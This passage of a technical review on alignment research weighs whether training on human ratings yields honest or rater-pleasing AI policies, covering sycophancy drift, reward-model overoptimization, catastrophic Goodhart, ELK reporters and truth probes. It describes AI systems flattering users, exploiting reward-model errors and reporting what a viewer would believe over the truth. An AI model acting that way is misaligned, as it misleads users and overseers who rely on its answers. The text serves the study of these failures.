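where U is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than the given one. U^(N−1) is the chance that an answer beats N − 1 rivals. With N = 16, an answer at the 95th percentile has a 46 percent chance, and a median answer has a chance of about 3 in 100,000. As with the KL formula, more pressure gives more weight to the top of the distribution. The difference is that this formula describes the procedure exactly, while a real training run only approximates π*.

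Shapira and colleagues used best-of-N to test whether a tilt in the reward predicts the drift. They took questions from Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy test, in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored them. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the answers written to support the user had the higher average score. This share was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size.

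They then split the prompts by the direction of the tilt and applied best-of-N to a different model's answers. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts tilted towards agreement and fell on the others. The others were the majority, so optimization pressure made the model more truthful on most of these questions. A public version of the same model that had gone through reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the version before it. This is weaker evidence than the best-of-N test, because Shapira and colleagues did not train that version themselves on the reward models they had measured.

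The evidence supports the direction of the drift better than its size. The instructions may have changed more than the verdict. Supportive answers may also sound warmer or more assured, and reward models may score those qualities higher in themselves. Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment, so the 30 to 40 percent may partly reflect style. Not every prompt contains a real misconception, since one asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The theorems linking comparisons to drift also assume a reward model with unlimited data and training that reaches the exact optimum.

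### A penalty that cancels the drift

The same formulas give the smallest correction that stops training from adding sycophancy. Subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief, where

λ = max{0, (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀)}

In the first example the penalty is (1/3) · log 20.1 = 1, which equals the one unit of reward that agreement had earned. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that agree no more often than the base policy, training with this penalty produces the one closest in KL divergence to the result of ordinary training. In that sense, the policy keeps as much as possible of what it learned from the ratings.

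The correction only returns the model to its starting point, so if the base policy agreed 20 percent of the time, the corrected one still does. Finding a separate λ for each prompt would take too much computation at scale, so Shapira and colleagues propose a single value that holds sycophancy steady on average. Both versions need an agreement detector and training prompts on which the developers know the user is wrong. Under optimization pressure, a policy can exploit the detector's mistakes just as it exploits the raters'. Papadatos and Freedman had already found in 2024 that subtracting an agreement signal reduces sycophancy under best-of-N, but nobody has yet measured whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

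### When the score stops tracking the raters

So far the reward model has predicted the raters well, but it has errors of its own, and strong optimization exploits those too. In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller proxy reward models. When they optimized answers against a proxy, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy's score kept climbing, a pattern called reward-model overoptimization.

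With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, these formulas fitted the gold score:

- best-of-N: d · (a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. Under the best-of-N formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The KL divergence of best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 6 nats for N = 1,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the scores up to N = 60,000, at about 10 nats. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the decline. A larger policy started from a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

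Random noise in the proxy can't explain the decline. If the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, the gold score keeps rising, by half as much as the proxy's. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was fitted on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy might reward length even where more length no longer helps. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, so the effect doesn't depend on having a reward model.

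The gold model stood in for the raters, not the truth, and Gao and colleagues say that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between what raters choose and what they want. The decline after the peak therefore means that the policy has become worse at pleasing raters. It exploits quirks of the reward model to score well with answers that raters would reject if they saw them. Stopping at the peak preserves the raters' approval, but on questions where raters are predictably wrong, it also preserves their mistake. Periodically fitting the reward model to fresh ratings has the same limit, because it corrects the reward model's errors but reproduces the errors raters make.

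How far developers can push before the proxy fails depends on how many comparisons they have. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the developers allow. Once K exceeds about log M, further movement brings no real gain. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it doubles the useful KL budget and raises the achievable gain by about 41 percent. The researchers tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation when the labels were clean, although for the smallest proxy the data could not separate it from plain log M. Adding noise that changed a third of the labels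 left the trend in place.

A larger dataset makes it worthwhile to optimize harder, but the extra ratings don't remove systematic bias. Under the tilt formula, as optimization gets harder, the answers that a small bias favours become a large share of the total.

A KL budget also does little to prevent sycophancy in particular. Raising the rate of agreement with a false belief from 1 percent to 100 percent produces a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats, on the prompts concerned. If one prompt in a hundred contains a false belief, the average over all prompts rises by less than 0.05 nats, so a limit on the average would hardly constrain the change.

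### Rare answers with enormous rewards

A KL penalty discourages unusual answers, but whether it is strong enough depends on how large the errors in the reward can get. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error. The penalty can fail when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) as x grows.

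Suppose the base policy gives an answer with an error of at least t with probability 1/t², which is a heavy tail. A new policy gives such answers with probability 1/t and otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward rises by about 1, because one answer in every t earns an extra reward of about t. The KL divergence is about 0.006 nats for t = 1,000 and about 0.00001 for t = 1,000,000, so the policy can get this extra reward with almost no penalty by making rarer and more extreme errors. With a light tail, where the probability is e^(−t), the same change gives a KL divergence of about 1 nat however large t is.

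Kwa and colleagues prove the general result that if the base policy's reward is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward while their KL divergence from the base policy is arbitrarily close to zero. If the heavy tail comes from error in the reward rather than from true value, these policies need not be more useful than the base policy. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Nearly all of such a policy's answers would be those of the base policy, and the rest would be whatever triggers the enormous error, so the drift would be toward neither honesty nor pleasing raters. Training won't necessarily produce such a policy, since other policies also score highly, and capping the reward rules the problem out.

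If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper bound, then the true value of the best policy's answers rises without limit as the penalty weakens. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed. They scored 30,000 random strings with two of the models and 16,000 answers written by a chat model with one. The scores for the written answers were roughly normal. They also searched for strings with extreme rewards. Using the highest-reward string for 1 percent of answers would have added over 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

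Independence is harder to defend, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems not to hold in practice. Systematic rater error violates it because, when raters share a misconception, the error is high for false answers and low for true ones. A light tail then prevents absurd answers from dominating but doesn't stop plausible falsehoods, whose rewards are only slightly too high.

### Training without the penalty

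Whether a KL penalty is used currently depends on where the reward comes from. For rewards learned from human preferences, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty as typical, because a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit its errors. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program instead checks the answer against a solution or runs tests on the code. A penalty is still common there, according to *Sparsity Curse* (2026), but several large runs have dropped it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two examples from 2025. Hu and colleagues improved reasoning with rule-based rewards and no KL term, and Yu and colleagues removed the term because good reasoning may require moving far from the initial model.

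*Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) switched off the KL penalty while training Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on reasoning tasks with a checkable reward. It found only a modest difference in performance for every algorithm it tested. These results provide little evidence about flattery, because the tasks had checkable rewards.

The best evidence on the KL penalty in training against a reward model still comes from Gao and colleagues, who set the penalty to zero in all but one group of their reinforcement learning runs. Where they varied it, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made the policy stop sooner, much as ending training early would have. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Their algorithm also limited how much the policy could change at each step, which slowed the drift even without a penalty.

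A KL penalty can still matter when many policies earn the same reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a pass/fail reward is the same for every policy that always passes, whether it gives one correct solution each time or a wide variety. A weak penalty breaks the tie in favour of the policy closest to the base policy. Likewise, on questions where raters make no mistakes, the honest policy and the rater-pleasing policy earn the same reward, so a penalty favours whichever is closer to the base policy.

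## Which policy is simpler to describe

When ratings contain no errors, the honest policy and the rater-pleasing policy earn the same reward, so the inductive bias of training decides between them. That bias may be a simplicity prior, a preference for solutions with short descriptions. Under such a prior, a policy that takes 10 more bits to describe starts out about a thousand times less likely. The two policies share a model of the world, which may take up most of a large network but adds the same length to both descriptions. The comparison therefore depends on the last step, which uses that model to produce an answer.

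### A dictionary or a whole person

Christiano and colleagues begin by arguing that the honest policy, the direct translator, should be simpler to describe than the human simulator. A description of the direct translator has to list, for each human concept, where to find it in the predictor's internal model. A description of the human simulator has to include the concepts and everything that connects them in a person's mind, such as what thieves tend to do and how a camera image bears on where an object is. It also has to include a procedure for drawing conclusions from all this.

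Developers could strengthen this preference by adding a penalty for complexity to the loss. With perfect labels, the penalty alone would determine which of the two reporters training produces. Early stopping and weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, may also act as complexity penalties. Developers could also train a separate reporter for a single topic, such as where diamonds are. The translator would then need only a few entries, while the simulator would still need most of its model of the person, because what people believe about a diamond depends on many of their other beliefs.

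The counterexample is a predictor with a very large internal model. The simulator's description covers a human model, a way of reasoning with it, and a way of finding the video. None of these grows with the predictor, but the translator's description can. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents the room as rigid bodies, the translator needs a rule for which bodies are people. If it uses molecules, the translator must first assemble them into bodies, and atoms or fields would add further steps. Eventually the translator's description becomes longer than the simulator's. Christiano and colleagues concede that the example is unrealistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity, but they find it plausible that translation is already complicated for existing networks.

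Christiano and colleagues call this difficulty an ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of things and properties that a person or model uses to describe the world. A model's ontology can also be coarser than ours. For example, a model might forecast events from principles about how ideas spread through societies, without representing what any individual believes. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which the model's internal categories are neither finer nor coarser than ours and have no short explanation in our terms.

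Another proposal is to penalize reporters that work with many different predictors. A translator depends on which internal part of its predictor tracks which thing, so it fails when attached to another predictor. A simulator only has to find the video, so it would work with many predictors and be penalized. But it could avoid the penalty by storing a description of its own predictor and giving nonsense answers when attached to any other. That description can be short if the predictor is huge but simple, like a simulation of countless atoms that all obey the same few laws.

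### A model that already predicts people

The argument for honesty assumes that training has to build the human model from scratch. In *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano pointed out that an AI system may need to predict people anyway, for example to make money in a market. It can then reuse that ability to predict what raters will approve, while it may still have to learn how to translate its internal reasoning into words. A language model is an extreme case, because it is first trained to predict text that people wrote.

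The same reasoning can favour the honest policy. If the network already represents which statements are true, in terms close to ours, the honest policy only has to find and read out that representation. The length of each policy's description therefore depends heavily on what the network already contains. As an invented example, suppose a translator takes 4,000 bits and a human model built from scratch takes 10,000, while pointing to an existing human model takes 500 and pointing to an existing representation of truth takes 400.

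| What the network already contains | Honest policy | Rater-pleasing policy | Simpler policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4,000 | 10,000 | Honest, by 6,000 bits |
| A human model | 4,000 | 500 | Rater-pleasing, by 3,500 bits |
| A representation of truth | 400 | 10,000 | Honest, by 9,600 bits |
| Both | 400 | 500 | Honest, by 100 bits |

Ontology mismatch changes the first two rows. If each further layer of abstraction between the model's concepts and ours adds 2,000 bits to the translator, the honest policy in the first row is no longer simpler after three layers and takes longer to describe after four. In the second row, the honest policy already takes longer to describe, and each layer widens the gap.

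The last row is probably the closest to a modern language model, but its result is fragile. If the pointer to the truth took 600 bits instead of 400, the rater-pleasing policy would be simpler. At the error rates used earlier, even a real lead of 100 bits would disappear after a little over 400 questions, while the third row's lead of 9,600 bits would last for almost 39,000.

### Making the translator pay for itself

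Christiano proposed a way to remove the disadvantage in the second row. He noticed that a network with both a human model and a translator encodes the meanings of words twice, once in the human model, because people's answers depend on them, and again in the translator. The rater-pleasing policy is shorter because it uses the human model's knowledge of language. Christiano wanted to specify the translator first instead, and use it to narrow down the human model.

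Let the whole picture of the world, people included, take N bits. Under a plain simplicity prior, the honest policy costs N + 4,000 bits and the rater-pleasing policy N + 500. Christiano's method would train a network with two outputs, one for each policy, and would treat its description as having two stages:

1. The first stage specifies both outputs and half the picture of the world, leaving out everything about how people answer questions. This costs N/2 + 4,500 bits.
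2. The second stage fills in the rest, but only in ways that make the two outputs agree on a set of questions where people are known to answer correctly.

The agreement condition saves bits because it rules out most ways of filling in the rest. If one in eight passed, choosing among those would take 3 fewer bits. If the questions are varied enough, only people who use words correctly will agree with the translator. Suppose a randomly chosen human model agrees with probability 1 in 2^4,000, the same as the chance of picking the translator at random. The second stage then takes N/2 − 4,000 bits. This saving offsets the 4,000 bits needed to specify the translator, and the total is N + 500.

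This only produces a tie. To break it, Christiano would add questions that ordinary labelling gets wrong but a more careful process, with extra records and AI assistance, gets right. A policy that predicts ordinary labels no longer fits the training data. If predicting the careful process takes 1,000 bits, a policy that does so takes N + 1,000 bits to describe, while the two-output network, with the honest policy giving the answers, still takes N + 500. Christiano called the assumptions behind this step somewhat heroic and thought the specifics of the proposal were unlikely to hold up.

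Christiano soon described a case that the method did not seem to handle, in which a model answers with HumanAnswer, the formula given earlier for what an idealized person would conclude from the camera's view. Such a model uses the human picture of the world without having to predict how people behave. The honest policy requires a mapping from the model's picture to the human one. The human picture may have a short description, because people may have arrived at it by looking for simple explanations of what they see. There is no similar reason to expect the mapping to be short. Christiano was not confident in this argument either, and he allowed that the mapping might be simple. More elaborate evidence might also help the honest policy, since a simulator has to model how the evidence was gathered, but he suspected that a simulator could often find a shortcut that leaves out the details.

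### From bits to gradient descent

Gradient descent does not compute description lengths, and it is unclear how to measure them for these policies in a real network. Christiano used an approximation in which gradient descent fits the data while penalizing the distance the weights move from their starting values. A policy then counts as simple if a small change to the starting network produces it. A chatbot starts as a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so it already has much of what it needs to predict people. How simple honesty is depends on whether that model also has a representation of truth that a small change could connect to its answers.

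Researchers use probes to look for an internal distinction between true and false statements. A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a text. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so it amounts to a direction in the space of activations. The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect probe gives 1, and a value near 0 means the probe ranks false statements above true ones.

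There is reason to expect such a direction even in a model that only predicts text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes a toy world in which every subject has one correct attribute, and each training text states attributes for two subjects. In a small share of texts, the attributes are random. Because the two statements in a text tend to be reliable or unreliable together, a model that works out whether the first is true can better predict the second. With 100 attributes and a tenth of the texts corrupted, this knowledge would cut the average loss on the second attribute from about 1.1 bits to 0.7. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) summarizes a similar proposal by Joshi and colleagues that models learn to sort the writers of their training text into truthful and untruthful groups.

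Reliable writers are always right in the toy world, but real writers can share a mistake, and marking that mistake as false would not help a model trained on their text. A direction learned this way might therefore represent what a careful author would write. That is enough to catch flattery, but it doesn't help with facts that no author knows, such as an undetectable theft from the vault.

### Does one direction represent truth?

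In 2023, Marks and Tegmark built a probe from the difference between a model's average activations on true and false statements. It also separated true from false statements on some factual subjects it had not been trained on. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements at every layer of a network. From the fourth layer on, they were nearly perfect on statements of the same kind. On the negated versions, however, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. These probes had presumably learned to detect whether the words in a sentence belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France." The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

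It also shrinks in more capable models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested whether probes carried over to negated statements on six topics. They carried over on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B, and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. However, *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes often failed when moved from one task to another, and that the directions for different tasks had little in common. Its three models had at most about 8 billion parameters, which may explain part of the conflict.

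Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) offer a fuller explanation in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They argue that a network holds many truth directions, some general and some specific to one domain, and that a probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture. Two such probes may therefore point in different directions even though a shared one exists. The usual measure of similarity between directions is also misleading, because most of the variation in activations lies along fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions in their main model, Llama-3.3-70B. When they weighted dimensions by how much the activations vary along them, they could predict almost perfectly how well a probe would carry over to another domain (an R² of 0.98, against 0.56 for the usual measure). The small number of dimensions also suggests that a few hundred bits is a plausible length for a pointer, since 100 coefficients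 at 4 bits each take 400 bits.

Ying and colleagues' probes carried over well between five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, events in fiction, and ethics. But they failed on the case that matters most for the choice between the two policies. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a biography in which the user claimed expertise and stated an answer. They paired each case where the model switched to the user's answer with one where it kept its own. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth barely separated the two groups, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so a general direction does exist.

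For the invented description lengths, this means that a short pointer to the truth exists, but ordinary training questions don't single it out. Many directions fit the factual questions equally well, and most of them misclassify the model's replies when it yields to a user. The sycophancy test may not measure lying, because a model that defers to a self-described expert may have changed its estimate of the answer. The strong result from joint training shows that the two kinds of reply differ inside the model, but it doesn't establish how to describe the difference.

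Two further results count against assuming that models use the general direction. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the AUROC of probes trained on factual kinds of truth and tested on sycophantic answers fell from 0.74 to 0.62 after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Post-training made the model represent sycophancy less like other falsehoods, but comparing finished models can't show whether human ratings or another part of the process caused this. Ying and colleagues also found that pushing the model's activations along the domain-specific directions made it more confident in correct answers, while pushing them along the general direction made it slightly worse. The model's answers may therefore not depend on the general direction, even though a probe can read it.

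### Models that err on cue

The truth and a model's answer usually match, so a probe that seems to read truth may only be reading what the model is about to answer. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) separated the two by training models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They trained eight open models separately on 12 sets of questions, which gave 96 models.

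They then trained probes only on prompts with Alice, where the model's answer matches the true one, and applied them to prompts with Bob. A probe that had learned to predict the model's output would reproduce Bob's mistakes. In the middle layers, probes mostly tracked the truth instead, and the best method recovered 89 percent of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. When trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, it still recovered 75 percent on average, but only 40 percent on science questions. Results were less predictable in later layers, as one would expect if a network first computes the answer and then selects its output.

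For some of the tasks this is not surprising, since a model can hardly add one to the first digit of a sum without computing the sum. But the representation persisted even where the flawed answer could be produced without working out the correct one. On questions about whether one sentence implies another, Bob only checks for words such as "not" or "never", and the best method still recovered 86 percent. The main limitation is that the same training taught the models both sets of answers. Mallen and colleagues gave them correct labels for Alice, so the models needed the truth for half of their task. A model trained only on flawed labels would not need the truth for this purpose.

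### Learning from a mistaken supervisor

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested what happens when a model is trained only on flawed labels. They trained a small language model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels. If, for example, the small model gets 60 percent right, the large model trained on its labels gets 75 percent, and the large model trained on correct labels gets 90 percent, then the large model trained on flawed labels has recovered half of the performance gap. A large model that perfectly copied the small one would recover none of it.

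Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, by a margin that depended on the task. On 22 standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, recovery could exceed 40 percent when the two models were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. For reward models, the task closest to RLHF, it was usually about 10 percent. The "correct" labels there are human preferences between chatbot answers, so that result measures how well a student recovers the raters' judgement from its supervisor's poor imitation of it, not whether the judgement was true.

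The students also copied some mistakes. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is only possible if they agreed on some wrong answers. More surprisingly, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives conditions under which this kind of correction must occur. Roughly, the student has to be unable to fit the supervisor's mistakes without making other errors. For example, if a supervisor mislabels a few film reviews that look to the student just like many correctly labelled ones, any simple rule that copies the mistakes will give wrong answers on the correctly labelled ones too.

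Changes in accuracy during training give some direct evidence about what gradient descent finds first. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on the true labels often rose at first and then fell, well before it had seen every example once. It seems to have learned the task early and the supervisor's mistakes later, which fits the idea that the correct rule is easier to learn. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap for reward models and 15 for the language tasks, but finding that moment requires the true labels. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, plain training on the supervisor's labels should end in perfect imitation of the supervisor.

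Adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even against the label, can slow its imitation of the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised median recovery on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. EleutherAI's *weak to strong*, a replication with smaller open models on 21 datasets, reports consistent gains over the supervisor. Several changes to the training were tested in that replication, and only a version of the confidence term showed possible signs of helping consistently. Using the term assumes that the student's first guess is closer to the truth than the label is. If the first guess is what a person would say, the extra confidence will reinforce that answer.

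These experiments favour the honest policy more than training on human ratings would. The large model's earlier training did not require it to predict a small model's mistakes, so imitating the supervisor means building a model of it from scratch, while the task itself is already familiar from human text. This is the case in the third row of the table, where honesty has its largest lead. When the supervisors are human raters, the model has already had much practice at predicting them, and the lead may be small or reversed. Burns and colleagues make the same point and warn that their results may overstate how well the method would work on future models.

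Results with real human mistakes are scarcer. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) used a task on which pretrained models do much better than people. Five annotators got only 53.8 percent of the labels right. Neither prompting a model with those labels nor the post-training of commercial chatbots brought out a model's full ability. The paper also tested a method that uses no human labels and looks for answers that are coherent according to the model. This method failed when the researchers secretly preferred poems that mention the sun, because mentioning the sun is not part of the model's notion of a good poem.

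Truth may often be present in the model but less prominent than another feature. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that standard test sets hide this problem because truth is usually their most prominent feature. They built datasets of three kinds, in which another feature was more prominent than truth, true and false examples were unbalanced, or some questions had no definite answer. No method they tried, including training on easy questions in the hope of truthful answers to hard ones, was reliable on any of the three, and combining methods only partly helped. What a rater would approve is a likely candidate for the more prominent feature, since it is present in every rated example.

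## Which policy is faster to compute

A short description can specify a long computation. "Try every combination until the lock opens" is one line of instructions, but following it may take years. A preference for policies that answer quickly, called a speed prior, could therefore lead training to a different policy than a preference for short descriptions would. Developers could create a speed prior by adding a penalty for computation to the loss, which Christiano and colleagues considered more promising than a penalty for complexity.

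### Reusing work already done

In the vault example, the direct translator reports what the predictor has already computed. The human simulator must infer what a person would conclude, which may involve many of that person's beliefs about the world, even for one simple question. If training penalizes computation, it seems to favour the translator.

The translator may lose this advantage if the predictor is very large. If the predictor tracks 10^13 variables, the translator may have to check so many of them that answering becomes slow, even if each check is quick. Christiano and colleagues give an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch between live and dead by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, and they think in terms of objects that move or flicker. To say whether an object is present,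 the translator has to compare every cell in its pattern, so an object with twice as many cells takes twice as long. The simulator works with the block counts, and its work grows more slowly as objects get larger. If the objects are large enough, the translator is slower.

But a large predictor also helps the translator. A person can't draw every conclusion that the evidence supports, and a simulator that imitates a careful person as well as it can gets more answers right the longer it computes. The translator uses inference that the predictor has already done, and a larger predictor has done more of it. The translator might therefore keep its advantage however large the predictor becomes.

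The translator's speed advantage disappears if the inference is easy on the training questions. If a person can understand every training video by going through a short checklist, the simulator needs only a small, fixed amount of computation, and the translator has little to save. Problems that nobody can solve quickly, such as reading an encrypted message without the key, don't help either, because the translator would probably fail on them too. The useful questions are ones whose answers the predictor has already worked out and a person could also reach from the evidence, but only with a lot of reasoning. An example might be a question about a video in which the diamond passes through forty pairs of hands in a crowded room.

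Christiano and colleagues leave open whether developers could build a training set with enough questions like this. Translation would also have to be the most efficient way to save time. A simulator might save more time by leaving out the parts of a person's reasoning that seldom change the answer. Comparing answers across many inputs might make simulation require more computation, a possibility discussed in "Whether comparing many answers favours the truth".

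### Charging for late stages of the computation

The human simulator needs the predicted video, which is the last thing the predictor computes. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalizing the reporter for all the computation behind whatever it reads, as well as for its own. If its own computation weren't penalized, the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the whole prediction without penalty.

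Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond in minute 10, and the screen rips in minute 60. The translator can report the theft once the predictor has simulated the first 10 minutes. The simulator needs all 60 minutes, six times as much simulation, because a viewer wouldn't notice the theft until the screen rips.

A more careful robber defeats the scheme. In minute 5 he alters the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, and he will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever detect the theft. From then on, the viewer is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it is safe remains open until minute 10. A reporter can take a shortcut by looking for an argument that *either* the diamond will be safe *or* the viewer will think so, and answering "safe" as soon as it finds one. On training questions where the viewer is always right, this shortcut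 never causes a mistake and sometimes saves time. With the careful robber, it gives a false answer five minutes before the truth is available.

This reporter uses whichever kind of argument comes first, so it is neither a pure translator nor a pure simulator. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible, though less than 50 percent likely, that better penalties could force a typical bad reporter to use translation as one of its methods. Developers could then try to remove the shortcuts and keep the translator, but they generally would not know the shortcuts in advance.

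### Bits and steps

A penalty on computation alone has an unhelpful winner, a lookup table that stores the answer to every training question. It is very fast and has no answer to any new question. A usable speed prior therefore has to count description length as well, for example with the score

bits + b · steps

where the lowest score wins and b sets the price of a step. Suppose the honest policy takes 4,000 bits and 100 steps per answer. The rater-pleasing policy reuses a human model that the network already contains, so it takes only 500 bits, but it needs 2,000 steps. The lookup table stores one bit for each of a million yes/no questions and needs 10 steps.

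| b | Honest policy | Rater-pleasing policy | Lookup table | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,100 | 2,500 | 1,000,010 | Rater-pleasing |
| 10 | 5,000 | 20,500 | 1,000,100 | Honest |
| 1,000 | 104,000 | 2,000,500 | 1,010,000 | Honest |
| 20,000 | 2,004,000 | 40,000,500 | 1,200,000 | Lookup table |

The honest policy takes 1,900 fewer steps than the rater-pleasing one but 3,500 more bits, so it beats that policy when b, the number of bits one step counts for, is above about 1.8. It takes 90 more steps than the lookup table but saves 996,000 bits, so it beats the table when b is below about 11,000.

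The width of that range depends on the invented numbers. If a very large predictor makes the honest policy take 1,500 steps, the range shrinks to between 7 and about 670. If easy training questions cut the rater-pleasing policy to 90 steps, the honest policy is both longer and slower, and no value of b will make training favour it. The same happens if some rater-pleasing policy with clever shortcuts takes 3,000 bits and 90 steps. More training data helps the honest policy only against the lookup table. With ten million questions, the upper limit rises to about 111,000, but the lower limit doesn't change.

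The result also depends on how the score counts steps. Some theoretical work adds the logarithm of the number of steps instead of the number itself. The honest policy then scores about 4,007 and the rater-pleasing policy 511, because a twentyfold difference in speed changes the score by only 4.3 bits.

Nobody knows how to find the right balance of speed and simplicity in advance. If they had to use existing methods, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different balances and distrust an action if any of them reported tampering. They expect a reporter that fails to give the answer a person would have given, so a lone alarm is more credible than the majority that contradicts it. This only works if at least one reporter detects the tampering, and it breaks down if training rewards reporters for raising alarms.

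### What fast policies miss

A policy can be fast and fail on new questions without being a lookup table. Suppose a network learns to add long numbers from examples in which a carry never travels more than three places. The general rule passes the carry along as far as needed. A faster rule looks back only three places, makes no mistakes in training, and gets 99,999 + 1 wrong. A simplicity prior would favour the general rule, because stating the limit takes extra bits. More varied training data would also remove the problem, if developers knew which cases to add.

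How serious such failures are depends on how speed is measured. A program's running time is the number of steps it takes in sequence. A circuit is a network of simple gates. Its size is the total number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates in the longest chain from input to output. The table gives rough estimates for each measure.

| Measure | Lookup table with a million entries | Translator that reads 10^13 variables |
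|---|---|---|
| Running time | About 10 steps, if reading memory is cheap | At least 10^13 steps |
| Circuit size | About a million switches in the simplest design | At least about 10^13 gates |
| Circuit depth | About 20 layers | Over 40 layers |

The translator can be shallow because its gates can work in parallel. If each gate combines two inputs, 44 layers are enough to combine 10^13 variables. The objection that a large predictor makes translation slow is therefore much weaker under a depth penalty, provided each variable needs only a simple check. A lookup table can also be shallow, though not always shallower than a general rule. A circuit can tell whether a number is odd by reading only the last digit, while a table of a million numbers still needs 20 layers. Most questions worth asking a model need more than 20 layers of reasoning, however, so the table is shallower for those.

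Circuit size penalizes large tables and has no b to tune, because every gate adds to both the description and the work. Running time alone can't define a prior, because a programmer can always add code that never runs. Infinitely many programs therefore run equally fast, and if they all had the same probability, the total could not be 1. Circuit size avoids this problem because only finitely many circuits have a given size. But it's unknown whether the relative weight it gives to description and work would favour the honest policy.

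Experiments with real networks give a reason to be wary of penalizing size. As researchers enlarge a network, its error on new examples often falls, then rises to a peak around the point where the network can just fit all its training data, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The smallest network that fits the data would be at the peak. Researchers usually make the networks wider while keeping their depth the same, so the result is evidence against penalizing total computation but provides little evidence about penalizing depth.

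The human brain is some evidence that a learner can do well with few consecutive steps, since it has a vast memory but slow neurons. But the equations of quantum mechanics are short and take a huge amount of computation to simulate, so a strong speed prior would lead us to reject the best available theory of matter. A network may also search internally for a way to answer. A quick search tends to find methods that are easy to specify, which need not be fast, so even with a speed penalty on the whole network, the search could still find simple methods rather than fast ones.

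### What a language model pays for computation

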